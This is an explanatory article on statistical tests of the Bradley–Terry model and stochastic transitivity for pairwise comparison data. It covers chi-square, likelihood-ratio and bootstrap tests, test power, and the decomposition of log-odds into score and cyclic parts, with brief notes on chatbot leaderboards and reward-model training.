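# Testing whether pairwise comparison data fit the Bradley–Terry model or stochastic transitivity

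## The models, the forms of transitivity and what a test can show

Pairwise comparison data record the results of contests between two items, such as a chess game, a shopper's choice between two brands, or a reader's vote between two chatbot answers. Statisticians use such data to rank items and predict future contests. They most commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a single score. The difference between two items' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Many authors call it the "Bradley–Terry–Luce" model, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived the same formula from an axiom about choice in 1959.

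Real comparisons can violate the assumption that each item has a single score. For example, a weak team may have a style that troubles one particular champion, and shoppers may weigh price in one comparison and quality in another. Statistical tests can detect such violations, but some testable assumptions are much weaker than others, and a test result applies only to the assumption tested.

### The win-probability matrix and the Bradley–Terry model

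Each entry p_ij of the win-probability matrix P is the probability that item i beats item j. If the order of presentation has no influence, p_ji equals 1 − p_ij, so n items give n(n−1)/2 free entries. A position effect, such as home advantage in football, breaks that equality. For this reason, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, treat "i against j" and "j against i" as two different contests.

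The data consist of wins and losses, not P itself, and often cover only some of the pairs. The comparison graph has a vertex for each item and an edge between any two items that were compared at least once.

Under the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a score w_i, and the log-odds that i beats j are the difference of two scores:

log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = w_i − w_j

With strengths π_i = exp(w_i), the same model is p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j). Adding a constant to every score w_i leaves every p_ij unchanged, so the model describes all n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities with n − 1 free parameters. For ten items, that is 9 parameters for 45 probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe this reduction as the reason the model is both simple and limited.

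If A beats B with probability 0.80 and B beats C with probability 0.667, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The odds that A beats C must then be 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. Any two of the three probabilities determine the third, so any other value of p_AC violates the model.

### Other link functions

The curve that turns a score difference into a probability is the link function F. (Some statisticians reserve the name for its inverse.) In Bradley–Terry it is the logistic curve. A generalized Thurstone model is any model of the form

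p_ij = F(w_i − w_j)

with a fixed increasing F that satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give the usual motivation. Each item's performance on the day is its score plus random noise, and the better performance wins. Gaussian noise leads to the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, leads to Bradley–Terry.

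Thurstone's model also fixes p_AC in the running example, but at 0.898 instead of 0.889. This gap of under one percentage point would take thousands of games to detect. Hamilton and colleagues also report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The choice of link function F can still matter. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, argues that fixing F in advance risks misspecification, where no choice of scores reproduces the process behind the data. He instead alternates between estimating the scores and estimating F, requiring only that F never decrease.

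### Strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity

One can also drop the scores and the curve, and ask only that the probabilities respect an order. Three such conditions are standard. All of them concern triples in which i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, and they differ in the lower limit they place on p_ik:

- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): p_ik is at least the larger of p_ij and p_jk.
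- Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST): p_ik is at least the smaller of p_ij and p_jk.
- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST): p_ik is at least one half.

In the running example, SST requires p_AC to be at least 0.80. A value of 0.82 satisfies SST but not Bradley–Terry. A value of 0.70 satisfies MST but not SST, because A beats the weakest item, C, less often than it beats the middle item, B. A value of 0.55 satisfies only WST. A value of 0.40 produces a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

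Every Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies SST. If i is favoured over j and j over k, both log-odds are zero or positive, and the log-odds for i against k are their sum, which is at least as large as either. The same argument works for any increasing link function, because it needs only that score differences add up. SST implies MST because the larger of two numbers is at least the smaller. MST implies WST because both rates are at least one half. The converse of each implication is false, as the values 0.82, 0.70 and 0.55 show.

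Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, proved that SST has an equivalent form that is often easier to use. SST holds exactly when the favoured item in any pair does at least as well as the other against every third opponent, that is, when p_ij being at least one half implies that p_ik is at least p_jk for every k. If the items are sorted from strongest to weakest, each row of P is therefore at least as large, entry by entry, as the row below it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on testing theories of random choice, relates the condition to three points on a line, where the distance between the outer two is at least as large as either inner gap.

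MST corresponds to a score difference divided by a distance. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), the economists He and Natenzon proved that a matrix satisfies MST exactly when

p_ij = F( (u_i − u_j) / d_ij )

for some scores u and some distance d that obeys the triangle inequality. One can read d as a measure of how hard two items are to compare. It is easy to see why such a matrix satisfies MST. Going from A to C, the score differences add up, while the distance is at most the sum of the two shorter distances. The ratio for A against C is therefore at least a weighted average of the other two ratios, and an average is never below its smallest member. It can fall below the largest, which is how SST fails.

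WST holds exactly when the items can be ranked, possibly with ties, so that a higher item wins more than half the time against every lower one and tied items each win half the time against each other. It can fail even when every person's preferences are transitive. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give a population in which two fifths rank three items 1, 2, 3, one fifth rank them 3, 1, 2, and two fifths rank them 2, 3, 1. The pooled probabilities form a cycle, since a randomly drawn person prefers 1 to 2 with probability 0.6, 2 to 3 with probability 0.8, and 3 to 1 with probability 0.6.

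### How much wider SST is than any score model

Davidson and Marschak noted that for exactly three alternatives, SST is sufficient for a representation by scores. For example, suppose p_BC is 0.667, p_AB is 0.80 and p_AC is 0.82. If C, B and A have scores 0, 1 and 3, the score differences for these pairs are 1, 2 and 3, and any increasing curve F that passes through the three probabilities at those differences fits the data. A rejection of Bradley–Terry on three items may therefore mean only that the logistic curve was wrong.

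From four items on, SST is strictly wider. Shah and colleagues prove it with four cars. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 0.75, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 0.625. Car 1 beats car 3 with probability 0.875, as does car 2. Cars 1 and 2 always beat car 4. The rows are in order, so SST holds. Now suppose that scores and some non-decreasing F produced these numbers. Since p_12 exceeds p_34,

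w_1 − w_2 > w_3 − w_4.

Add w_2 − w_3 to both sides:

w_1 − w_3 > w_2 − w_4.

Therefore p_13 must be at least p_24. But p_13 is 0.875 and p_24 is 1, so no combination of scores and link function can produce the matrix.

A buyer with two criteria could easily produce this matrix. In Shah and colleagues' example, the four cars run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. The buyer always takes the more economical car when the gap is at least 10 kilometres, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. Fuel economy therefore decides the contests of cars 1 and 2 against car 4, and comfort decides the rest. The argument still holds after small changes to every entry, so it does not depend on any victory being certain. The discrepancy also persists in larger problems, because Shah and colleagues construct SST matrices for any number of items from four upwards whose average squared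 distance from every score model stays above a fixed constant.

The proof uses an older inequality, which Davidson and Marschak called the quadruple condition: if p_ab is at least p_cd, then p_ac is at least p_bd. In their experiment on choices between wagers, they tested only its consequences for triples. Data can pass every check on triples even when no score model fits them.

This wider class has some empirical support. Shah and colleagues cite choice experiments from 1997 in which every parametric curve tested was rejected, while SST usually held. They say they stop at SST because MST and WST are too loose to improve the worst-case accuracy of an estimate of P.

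### The cycle condition

Bradley–Terry has a signature that one can check without estimating any scores. Write L_ij for the log-odds that i beats j, and go around a closed loop of items, for instance from A to B to C and back to A. Under the model,

L_AB + L_BC + L_CA = (w_A − w_B) + (w_B − w_C) + (w_C − w_A) = 0.

Every score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for a loop of any length. Hamilton and colleagues credit the condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1955 wrote it as a transitivity of odds, in which the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. In terms of probabilities, the condition is called the product rule, and it states that the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance that all three games go the other way. When p_AC is 0.889, both chances are about 0.059.

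Conversely, suppose every pair has a known probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the log-odds around every triangle sum to zero. Pick any item r as a reference and give each item i the score w_i = L_ir. The triangle through i, r and j then gives L_ij = L_ir + L_rj = w_i − w_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

For the running example, the loop sums are as follows.

| p_AC | Conditions that hold | L_AB + L_BC + L_CA |
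|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | Bradley–Terry, SST, MST, WST | 0 |
| 0.82 | SST, MST, WST | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | MST, WST | 1.23 |
| 0.55 | WST | 1.88 |
| 0.40 | none (a cycle) | 2.48 |

The loop sum can therefore be nonzero even when the favourites do not form a cycle. In the rows for 0.82, 0.70 and 0.55, the favourites give the ranking A over B over C, but Bradley–Terry is false.

Loops also determine what can be tested with a data set. A connected comparison graph with n items and m edges has m − n + 1 independent loops. There are none if the graph is a tree, for example when one champion has met every challenger and the challengers have never met each other. Scores can then reproduce any set of probabilities on the observed pairs, so there is nothing to test. In every design, pairs that never met cannot be tested because, as Makur and Singh point out, data without a game between i and j are equally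 compatible with the Bradley–Terry value of p_ij and with any other.

### Where the assumption enters in AI

Chatbot leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor sees two anonymous answers to the same prompt and votes for one. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) describes how the scores are computed by logistic regression. Each vote is one row, with +1 in the column of one chatbot, −1 in the column of the other, and the winner as the outcome. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Arena-55K, a public extract of the votes, has 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. The model describes all 2,016 possible pairs of these chatbots with 63 free parameters.

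Arena, which runs the platform, normally multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. This rescaling does not change the predictions. Arena's policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, points readers to the open-source ranking code, so outsiders can repeat the fit on the votes that Arena releases.

Developers make the same assumption when they train reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The annotator marks one of two answers to a prompt as better. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the network's scores r for the two answers enter the loss

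−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice under Bradley–Terry, with the scores now coming from a network that reads the text.

A preference model does not have to derive its predictions from a difference of scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, describes two preference models. One scores each answer separately and guides the training. The other takes both answers as input and predicts the winner directly, so its form doesn't impose this constraint.

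### Null hypothesis, errors and separation

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement about P that the analyst rejects only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. In most of the literature on pairwise comparisons, the null is that P satisfies the model, and the alternative is that it does not. The analyst computes a test statistic from the data and rejects the null when the statistic exceeds a cutoff.

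A type I error is rejecting a true null, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. Analysts commonly set the cutoff to keep the probability of a type I error at 5 percent. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting a false null, and it depends on how far the null is from the truth. If a matrix violates Bradley–Terry only very slightly, no realistic amount of data will reveal the violation.

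Theoretical analyses therefore measure the violation by the separation, which is the distance from the true P to the nearest matrix that satisfies the model. Makur and Singh, in their work on Thurstone models, square the gap in every entry, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by n. The result is roughly the typical error per entry under the best possible scores. For the running example with p_AC at 0.82, the nearest Bradley–Terry matrix has p_AB near 0.77, p_BC near 0.65 and p_AC near 0.86, and the separation is about 0.025. With p_AC at 0.40, the separation is about 0.15.

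The critical threshold is the smallest separation from the model that some test can reliably detect. A test is reliable at distance ε if two probabilities sum to at most one half: that of a type I error in the worst case under the null, and that of a type II error in the worst case among all matrices at least ε from the model. Makur and Singh remark that one half is arbitrary and that any constant between 0 and 1 would serve.

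The same relation also gives the sample complexity, which is the number of comparisons a test needs to detect a given separation. If every pair is compared k times, the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). For a fixed set of items, detecting a violation half as large therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

### Why non-rejection is not evidence of fit

Suppose that each pair in the running example plays 30 games and that the true p_AC is 0.82, seven percentage points away from the value Bradley–Terry implies given the other two pairs. The true loop sum is then 0.56, but its estimate has a standard error of about 0.76. A test at the 5 percent level would reject Bradley–Terry in only about one data set in nine. Each pair would have to play about 430 games for the test to reach 80 percent power.

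A non-rejection is informative only if the power of the test is known. If the test had a high chance of detecting any separation above 0.05, for example, a non-rejection is a reason to think the separation is smaller than that. When the power is unknown, a non-rejection could be due to a good model or a small sample. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that failing to reject WST shows only that the evidence against it is insufficient. The paper therefore makes the violation of WST the null hypothesis, so that a rejection supports transitivity.

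With enough data, a test will reject even when the departure from the model is too small to matter, so the size of the misfit needs a separate estimate. The usual null also assumes that comparisons are independent and that each pair's probability is constant, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the formula for p_ij is wrong. For example, a player who improves during the season can trigger a rejection.

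Rejecting Bradley–Terry does not imply rejecting weaker conditions. Suppose that A wins 24 of 30 games against B, B wins 20 of 30 against C, and A wins only 12 of 30 against C. The loop sum is 2.48, about three and a half standard errors from zero, so Bradley–Terry can be rejected. The win counts also form a cycle, but they leave open whether the three items have a ranking. If p_AC were just above one half, WST would hold, and A would still win 12 or fewer of the 30 games against C about 18 percent of the time.

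## Chi-square and likelihood ratio tests when every pair is compared many times

When every pair has met many times, the observed win rates estimate the win-probability matrix well. The classical tests of fit compare the observed wins with the wins the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts.

### Computing the test

Let k_ij be the number of comparisons between items i and j, and a_ij the number that i won. The test has four steps.

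1. Fit the strengths π by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. At the maximum, each item's expected total of wins equals its actual total.
2. Compute the expected wins for each pair, e_ij = k_ij π_i / (π_i + π_j).
3. Sum the discrepancies over all ordered pairs that met, so that wins and losses both count. Pearson's statistic is X² = Σ (a_ij − e_ij)² / e_ij. The likelihood ratio statistic is G² = 2 Σ a_ij log(a_ij / e_ij).
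4. Compare the statistic with the chi-square distribution with (n−1)(n−2)/2 degrees of freedom.

Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) gives a simple iteration for the first step. It starts with equal strengths, then repeatedly replaces each π_i with item i's total wins divided by Σ_j k_ij / (π_i + π_j) and rescales. About ten rounds usually give four correct decimals. The fit can fail because an unbeaten item has no finite score. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that the fit succeeds exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

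G² is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the saturated model and Bradley–Terry. The saturated model gives every pair its own probability, and so reproduces the observed win rates exactly. It has n(n−1)/2 parameters and Bradley–Terry has n−1, so the test has n(n−1)/2 − (n−1) degrees of freedom, which is 1 for three items and 36 for ten. If only m pairs were compared and the comparison graph is connected, the degrees of freedom are m − n + 1, the number of independent loops in that graph.

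Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, developed a test of this type for Thurstone's model. He converted each proportion p into the angle arcsin √p, whose variance hardly depends on p, and summed the squared differences between fitted and observed angles. His degrees of freedom are the same, and he noted that the method applies to any paired comparison model that has degrees of freedom left over. Bradley credits the likelihood ratio test for Bradley–Terry to his own 1954 paper, and its extension to unequal numbers of comparisons to Dykstra in 1960.

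Bradley illustrates the test with Dykstra's data on four variations of a food product. Tasters made 372 judgments on five of the six pairs, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Variation 1 beat variation 2 in 28 of 140 judgments, and the fitted model predicts about 24. The other pairs are similarly close. X² is 2.00 and G² is 2.02, both well below the 5 percent cutoff of 5.99, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model.

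However, several hundred judgments were too few to exclude a substantial violation. The loop through variations 2, 3 and 1 has an estimated log-odds sum of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.47, giving a 95 percent interval from about −0.35 to 1.48. That interval includes 1.23, the loop sum that was enough to break SST in the previous section's running example.

### A 60/40 cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 times in 100. Every item has won 100 of its 200 games. The fitted scores depend only on these totals, so they are equal, and the model expects 50 wins each way in every pair. The likelihood ratio statistic is

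G² = 2 × 3 × [60 log(60/50) + 40 log(40/50)] ≈ 12.1

on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0005. Pearson's statistic is 12.0. Both reject Bradley–Terry decisively.

With 10 comparisons per pair and the same 6–4 split, the cycle is just as strong, but G² is only 1.2 (p = 0.27), so the test does not detect it.

Mosteller's analysis of three items shows how many comparisons the test needs. He assumed that all probabilities are near one half and that one of them differs by Δ from the value the other two imply. With k comparisons per pair, the test statistic is then distributed approximately as the square of a normal variable with mean Δ√(4k/3) and standard deviation 1. Near one half, the advantages simply add, so if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, A should beat C with probability 0.7. If the items instead form a cycle in which C beats A with probability 0.6, A beats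 C with probability only 0.4. Δ then has size 0.3, and the mean has size 0.346√k. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the mean must be about 2.80, which requires about 65 comparisons per pair.

| Comparisons per pair | G² if every pair splits exactly 60/40 | p-value | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 19% |
| 30 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 47% |
| 65 | 7.9 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 100 | 12.1 | 0.0005 | 93% |

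Mosteller calculated that the test rejects only about 16 percent of the time when the deviation is smaller, at 12.5 percentage points, and each pair is compared 48 times.

Adding items can also make a cycle harder to detect. Suppose A, B and C form the same 60/40 cycle within a group of ten items, and all the other pairs are even. The cycle contributes as much to the statistic as before, but the test now has 36 degrees of freedom, and chance variation in the other loops raises the cutoff from 3.8 to 51. The test then needs about 220 comparisons per pair for 80 percent power, or 9,900 in total. An analyst who suspected those three items in advance could have tested them alone with 195 comparisons in total.

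The test responds mainly to items that do not lie on a single scale. Mosteller expected it to be very poor at detecting a wrong noise distribution, which is consistent with how close the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry curves are. If some items perform more erratically than others, the size of the statistic depends on where those items lie on the scale.

### Fits that are too good

Mosteller tried his test on the 1948 season of baseball's American League, in which eight clubs played each other about 22 times. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, a good fit, since chance alone would produce a larger value more than 80 percent of the time. He thought the agreement in further baseball data was usually too good.

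He relayed a suggested explanation based on home advantage, a position effect. If a club wins a quarter of its away games and three quarters of its home games against a rival, its total number of wins varies less than it would over the same number of games with an even chance of winning each. The variance falls by a quarter, and the chi-square statistic shrinks with it. But the effect has to be very large to matter. With home and away probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the variance falls by only 1 percent.

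Dependence between judgments can shrink the statistic much more. Bradley also tabulates a taste test of eight coffees with 26 judgments on each of the 28 pairs. For these data, Pearson's statistic is only about 5 on 21 degrees of freedom. If the Bradley–Terry model held and the judgments were independent, fewer than one data set in a thousand would fit this well.

If each taster judged many pairs, that would explain the result. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) calls it more realistic to treat one person's comparisons as dependent. Suppose that every taster ranks the eight coffees in a random order and answers all 28 pairs accordingly. No taster then produces a cycle, whereas independent coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The statistic averages 7, one third of its 21 degrees of freedom, and almost never reaches the usual cutoff.

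Low power and repeated judging by the same people would both produce many non-rejections even where the model was wrong, which affects how much weight to give Bradley's remark that the model usually fitted well in his long experience with food and consumer tests. When the model did fail, he often found that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, and that this may have influenced the comparisons involving them.

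### Why the approximation fails with few comparisons

The chi-square approximation comes from a theorem that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938, which assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. The Durham University lecture notes *Chapter 4 Deviance* explain that the approximation can fail for a test against the saturated model, because that model may gain a parameter with each new observation. The approximation works when each free probability is estimated from many trials. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago give the rule of thumb that most of the counts should be at least 5. For paired comparisons, this means at least five wins and five losses in most pairs.

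The chi-square approximation can fail badly when each pair meets only once. As an extreme example, suppose that each pair of 21 items meets once and every item wins ten of its twenty games. The fitted scores are equal, so every game has a fitted probability of one half. X² is then exactly 210 and G² is about 291, no matter who beat whom. With 190 degrees of freedom, the 5 percent cutoff is about 223, so the likelihood ratio test always rejects Bradley–Terry for such results, while Pearson's test never does.

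This difficulty comes from pairs with only a few comparisons. Pairs that were never compared don't contribute to it, because they drop out of both the sum and the degrees of freedom. Dykstra suggested leaving the sparsest pairs out of Pearson's statistic and subtracting one degree of freedom for each. This works when only a few pairs are sparse, but it discards most of the data when most pairs are.

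### Simulating from the fitted model

A simulation procedure called a parametric bootstrap can replace the chi-square table. The analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model to the data and uses the fitted probabilities to simulate data sets with the same number of comparisons for each pair as the real data. The analyst then refits the model to each simulated data set and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

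The number of simulations matters when the p-value is close to the cutoff. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* uses the example of a published table with 39 observations in 35 cells, for which the chi-square approximation may be poor. A bootstrap with 1,000 simulations gave a p-value of 0.041, with a simulation error of about 0.006, so another run could give a value above 0.05. The paper's algorithm keeps simulating until there is very little chance of placing the p-value on the wrong side of the cutoff.

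Running more simulations does not remove every error, because the artificial data come from estimated scores, not the true ones. *A generalized ordinal quasi-symmetry model and its separability for analyzing multi-way tables* (2024) applied the bootstrap to 86 observations in 27 cells. The results agreed with the chi-square test for some models but not for others, and the paper recommends work on exact tests. An exact test of the Bradley–Terry model is possible in principle, because once the total wins of every item are fixed, the probabilities of the possible results no longer depend on the scores. The test compares the real results with other results that have the same totals.

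Simulation also cannot make G² a useful test of fit when no pair has met more than once, so such data need a different statistic. The saturated model then predicts every game perfectly, so G² depends only on the items' total wins. Two sets of results with the same schedule and totals have the same G² and the same simulated distribution, even if one contains many more cycles than the other.

### Large-scale theory for hypotheses about scores

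Recent theory shows that likelihood ratio tests can work with very few comparisons per pair, but for a different null hypothesis. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions*, assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and test whether a group of items has equal scores or whether the scores have particular values set in advance. Both the null and the alternative are Bradley–Terry models, so a rejection is evidence that the scores differ from the hypothesized ones, not that the model fails to fit the data.

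The main result covers hypotheses about a growing number r of scores. Subtracting r from twice the log-likelihood difference, then dividing by √(2r), gives a statistic whose distribution approaches a standard normal. When the hypothesis is that a fixed number of items have equal scores, the usual chi-square approximation holds even as the total number of items grows. The approximation fails when the hypothesis sets a fixed number of scores to particular values, and in simulations of this case the statistic's true distribution was far from chi-square.

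These results require at least one comparison for every pair, and scores that are not too far apart. Yan and colleagues leave open the case in which many pairs are never compared. One comparison per pair can be enough because each score is estimated from all of an item's comparisons. In a league of 30 teams where every pair plays three times, each score is estimated from 87 games, while each free probability in the saturated model is estimated from three. In simulations of such a league, Yan and colleagues found type I error rates between 5.2 and 5.5 percent for a nominal 5 percent test of equal scores.

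They applied the test to the 2020–21 NBA season. The top three teams in the Eastern Conference showed no significant difference in score (p = 0.759), but Philadelphia and Boston differed significantly (p = 0.031). Neither result is evidence for or against the Bradley–Terry model. In the 60/40 cycle, a test of equal scores gives a statistic of zero and a p-value of 1, but the test of fit rejects the model with a p-value of 0.0005.

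When each pair has few comparisons, an analyst can test the model itself against a much smaller alternative than the saturated model. Bradley does this for a position effect, adding one parameter for the item presented first and testing it on one degree of freedom. Such likelihood ratio tests can detect only the departures that the analyst includes in the alternative. Detecting arbitrary departures among many items requires other statistics, and minimax analysis gives the number of comparisons they need.

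## Measuring and testing cycles in the comparisons

A chi-square statistic summarizes the misfit of the Bradley–Terry model in one number. The table of log-odds contains more information because it splits into a part that item scores generate exactly and a part made up only of cycles. The model holds when the cyclic part is zero, so one way to test the fit is to check whether the observed cyclic part is larger than chance would produce.

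### Splitting the log-odds into scores and cycles

With three items, the cyclic part is the loop sum divided equally among the three pairs. In the running example with p_AC at 0.82, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 0.69 for B over C and 1.52 for A over C. The loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 1.39 + 0.69 − 1.52 = 0.56, and one third of that is 0.19. Subtracting 0.19 from each step of the loop leaves log-odds of 1.20 for A over B, 0.51 for B over C and 1.70 for A over C, which rises because the last step runs from C to A. Up to rounding, the third number is now the sum of the other two, and the differences between the scores 0.97 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.74 for C reproduce all three. Each score is the item's average log-odds, counting a zero for the item against itself.

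Mathematicians call this split the Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the whole table. The cyclic part therefore has a well-defined share of the total:

| p_AC | Score part (A over B, B over C, A over C) | Cyclic part per pair | Cyclic share of squares | Strongest condition that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | 1.39, 0.69, 2.08 | 0 | 0% | Bradley–Terry |
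| 0.82 | 1.20, 0.51, 1.70 | 0.19 | 2% | SST |
| 0.70 | 0.98, 0.28, 1.26 | 0.41 | 16% | MST |
| 0.55 | 0.76, 0.07, 0.83 | 0.63 | 48% | WST |
| 0.40 | 0.56, −0.14, 0.42 | 0.83 | 80% | none (a cycle) |

In the last row the scores rank C above B, even though B beats C two times out of three.

The same method works for any number of items, n, if every pair has been compared. Each item's score is its average log-odds, and the remainder is a combination of three-item cycles. The scores have n − 1 dimensions. The cyclic part has (n−1)(n−2)/2, which is also the number of degrees of freedom in the chi-square test. If some pairs were never compared, the data may also contain a "harmonic" part, made up of longer cycles that can't be broken down into triangles of compared pairs.

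Fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood does not recover the score part exactly. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain that this is because the likelihood compares probabilities, which are a nonlinear, logistic function of score differences. When p_AC is 0.82 and all pairs play equally often, the fitted score differences approach 1.20 and 0.55, while those in the score part are 1.20 and 0.51.

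A larger problem is that the scores depend on the schedule when the data have a cyclic part. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, study numerical outcomes such as goal margins, where average margins replace log-odds. In one of their examples, item 2 beats item 1 by two points on average, items 1 and 2 both beat item 4 by two points, and all other pairs are even. If every pair meets equally often, the least-squares scores of items 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0 and −1. If only the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 meet, the scores are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Item 4 is therefore joint first under the partial schedule but last when every pair meets. Singh and Davidov prove that the scores are the same under every schedule only if the cyclic part is zero.

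### When a cyclic part means a cycle

Preferences can be transitive even when the cyclic part is nonzero. Suppose i is favoured over j and j over k, with log-odds L_ij and L_jk, and let C be the loop sum L_ij + L_jk + L_ki. Okahara and colleagues express the three forms of stochastic transitivity as upper limits on C.

- SST holds for the triple if C is at most the smaller of L_ij and L_jk.
- MST holds if C is at most the larger of them.
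- WST holds if C is at most their sum.

In the running example, these limits are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. As p_AC falls from 0.82 to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the loop sum rises from 0.56 to 1.23, 1.88 and 2.48, crossing one more limit with each step down the table.

Singh and Davidov draw the same distinction between lack of fit, which is any nonzero cyclic part, and intransitivity, which requires the cyclic part to outweigh the score part. In their three-item example, the scores put each item α ahead of the next, and a cycle adds β to each step of the loop. SST holds as long as β is at most α/2. The favourites form a cycle only when β exceeds 2α, which is four times the threshold for violating SST.

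The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale. When p_AC is 0.82, the loop sum is 0.56 in log-odds but zero on the scale of a link function chosen to fit all three probabilities. When p_AC is 0.889, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, so the loop sum is zero in log-odds, but it is about 0.05 on Thurstone's Gaussian scale. When p_AC is 0.70, 0.55 or 0.40, no link function makes the loop sum zero, because these values violate SST and score models always satisfy it.

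Numerical outcomes raise the same issue. If strong teams ease off once they are far ahead, the margin between the best and worst teams will be smaller than the sum of the intermediate margins. The data will then have a cyclic part even though the better team always has the advantage.

### A test for numerical outcomes

The tests of Singh and Davidov assume that each result for a pair is the pair's true mean difference plus independent noise with variance σ². The null hypothesis is that the mean differences are differences of scores μ_i − μ_j. The analyst estimates the scores by least squares, and then computes

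R = Σ k_ij ( ȳ_ij − (μ̂_i − μ̂_j) )²,

where k_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j and ȳ_ij is their average result. For three items with k comparisons per pair, R is simply k/3 times the square of the observed loop sum.

Under the null, R behaves like a weighted sum of squared independent standard normal variables, with one term for each independent loop in the comparison graph. If the noise is normal and the sum covers every compared pair, all the weights equal σ², so R/σ² has a chi-square distribution. Cycles shift the normal variables away from zero and make R larger.

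For uneven schedules, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) adds two versions of the statistic that sum only over pairs with many comparisons. In a simulation with 30 items, most pairs had only two or three comparisons, but the pairs in a cycle had 20 each. The full statistic detected the cycle in 11 percent of data sets, and the restricted versions detected it in 68 and 69 percent.

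They also compare R with the test that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, which counts the triples whose majority results form a cycle. With 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles among four of the items, the Kendall–Smith test had a power of 7.8 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for R. A modified count that used the size of each loop sum reached 49.6 percent. Much of the Kendall–Smith test's low power therefore comes from ignoring margins, and the rest from treating each triple separately.

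An F-test can be even more powerful if it is applied to the triples that contain the cycles. With three weak cycles, its power was 71 percent, compared with 37 percent for R. But when the cycles were twice as strong and the F-test was applied to the wrong triples, its power was 35 percent, while R detected the cycles almost every time.

Singh and Davidov suggest applying the method to wins and losses by replacing ȳ_ij with the win rate and the score difference with the fitted Bradley–Terry probability. The resulting sum is Pearson's statistic without the division by p(1 − p), the variance of a single game. They report encouraging preliminary experiments but consider the method not fully satisfactory because it ignores that the data are binary. They leave finding a better test for Bradley–Terry as an open problem.

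### What the test cannot detect

In a complete schedule with many items, the power of the test depends on ψ, the root-mean-square size of the cyclic part per pair. Singh and Davidov's approximate power formula implies that a test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power when

ψ ≈ 2.2 σ / √(nk),

for n items and k comparisons per pair. This is the same rate as the critical threshold for testing Bradley–Terry.

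Because ψ averages over all pairs, a cycle confined to three items becomes harder to detect as the number of items grows, as with the chi-square test. If a single cycle adds σ to each of its three pairs, the test needs about 24 comparisons of every pair to detect it among 30 items, and about 82 among 100 items. More generally, Singh and Davidov show that cycles of bounded strength become undetectable if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of items.

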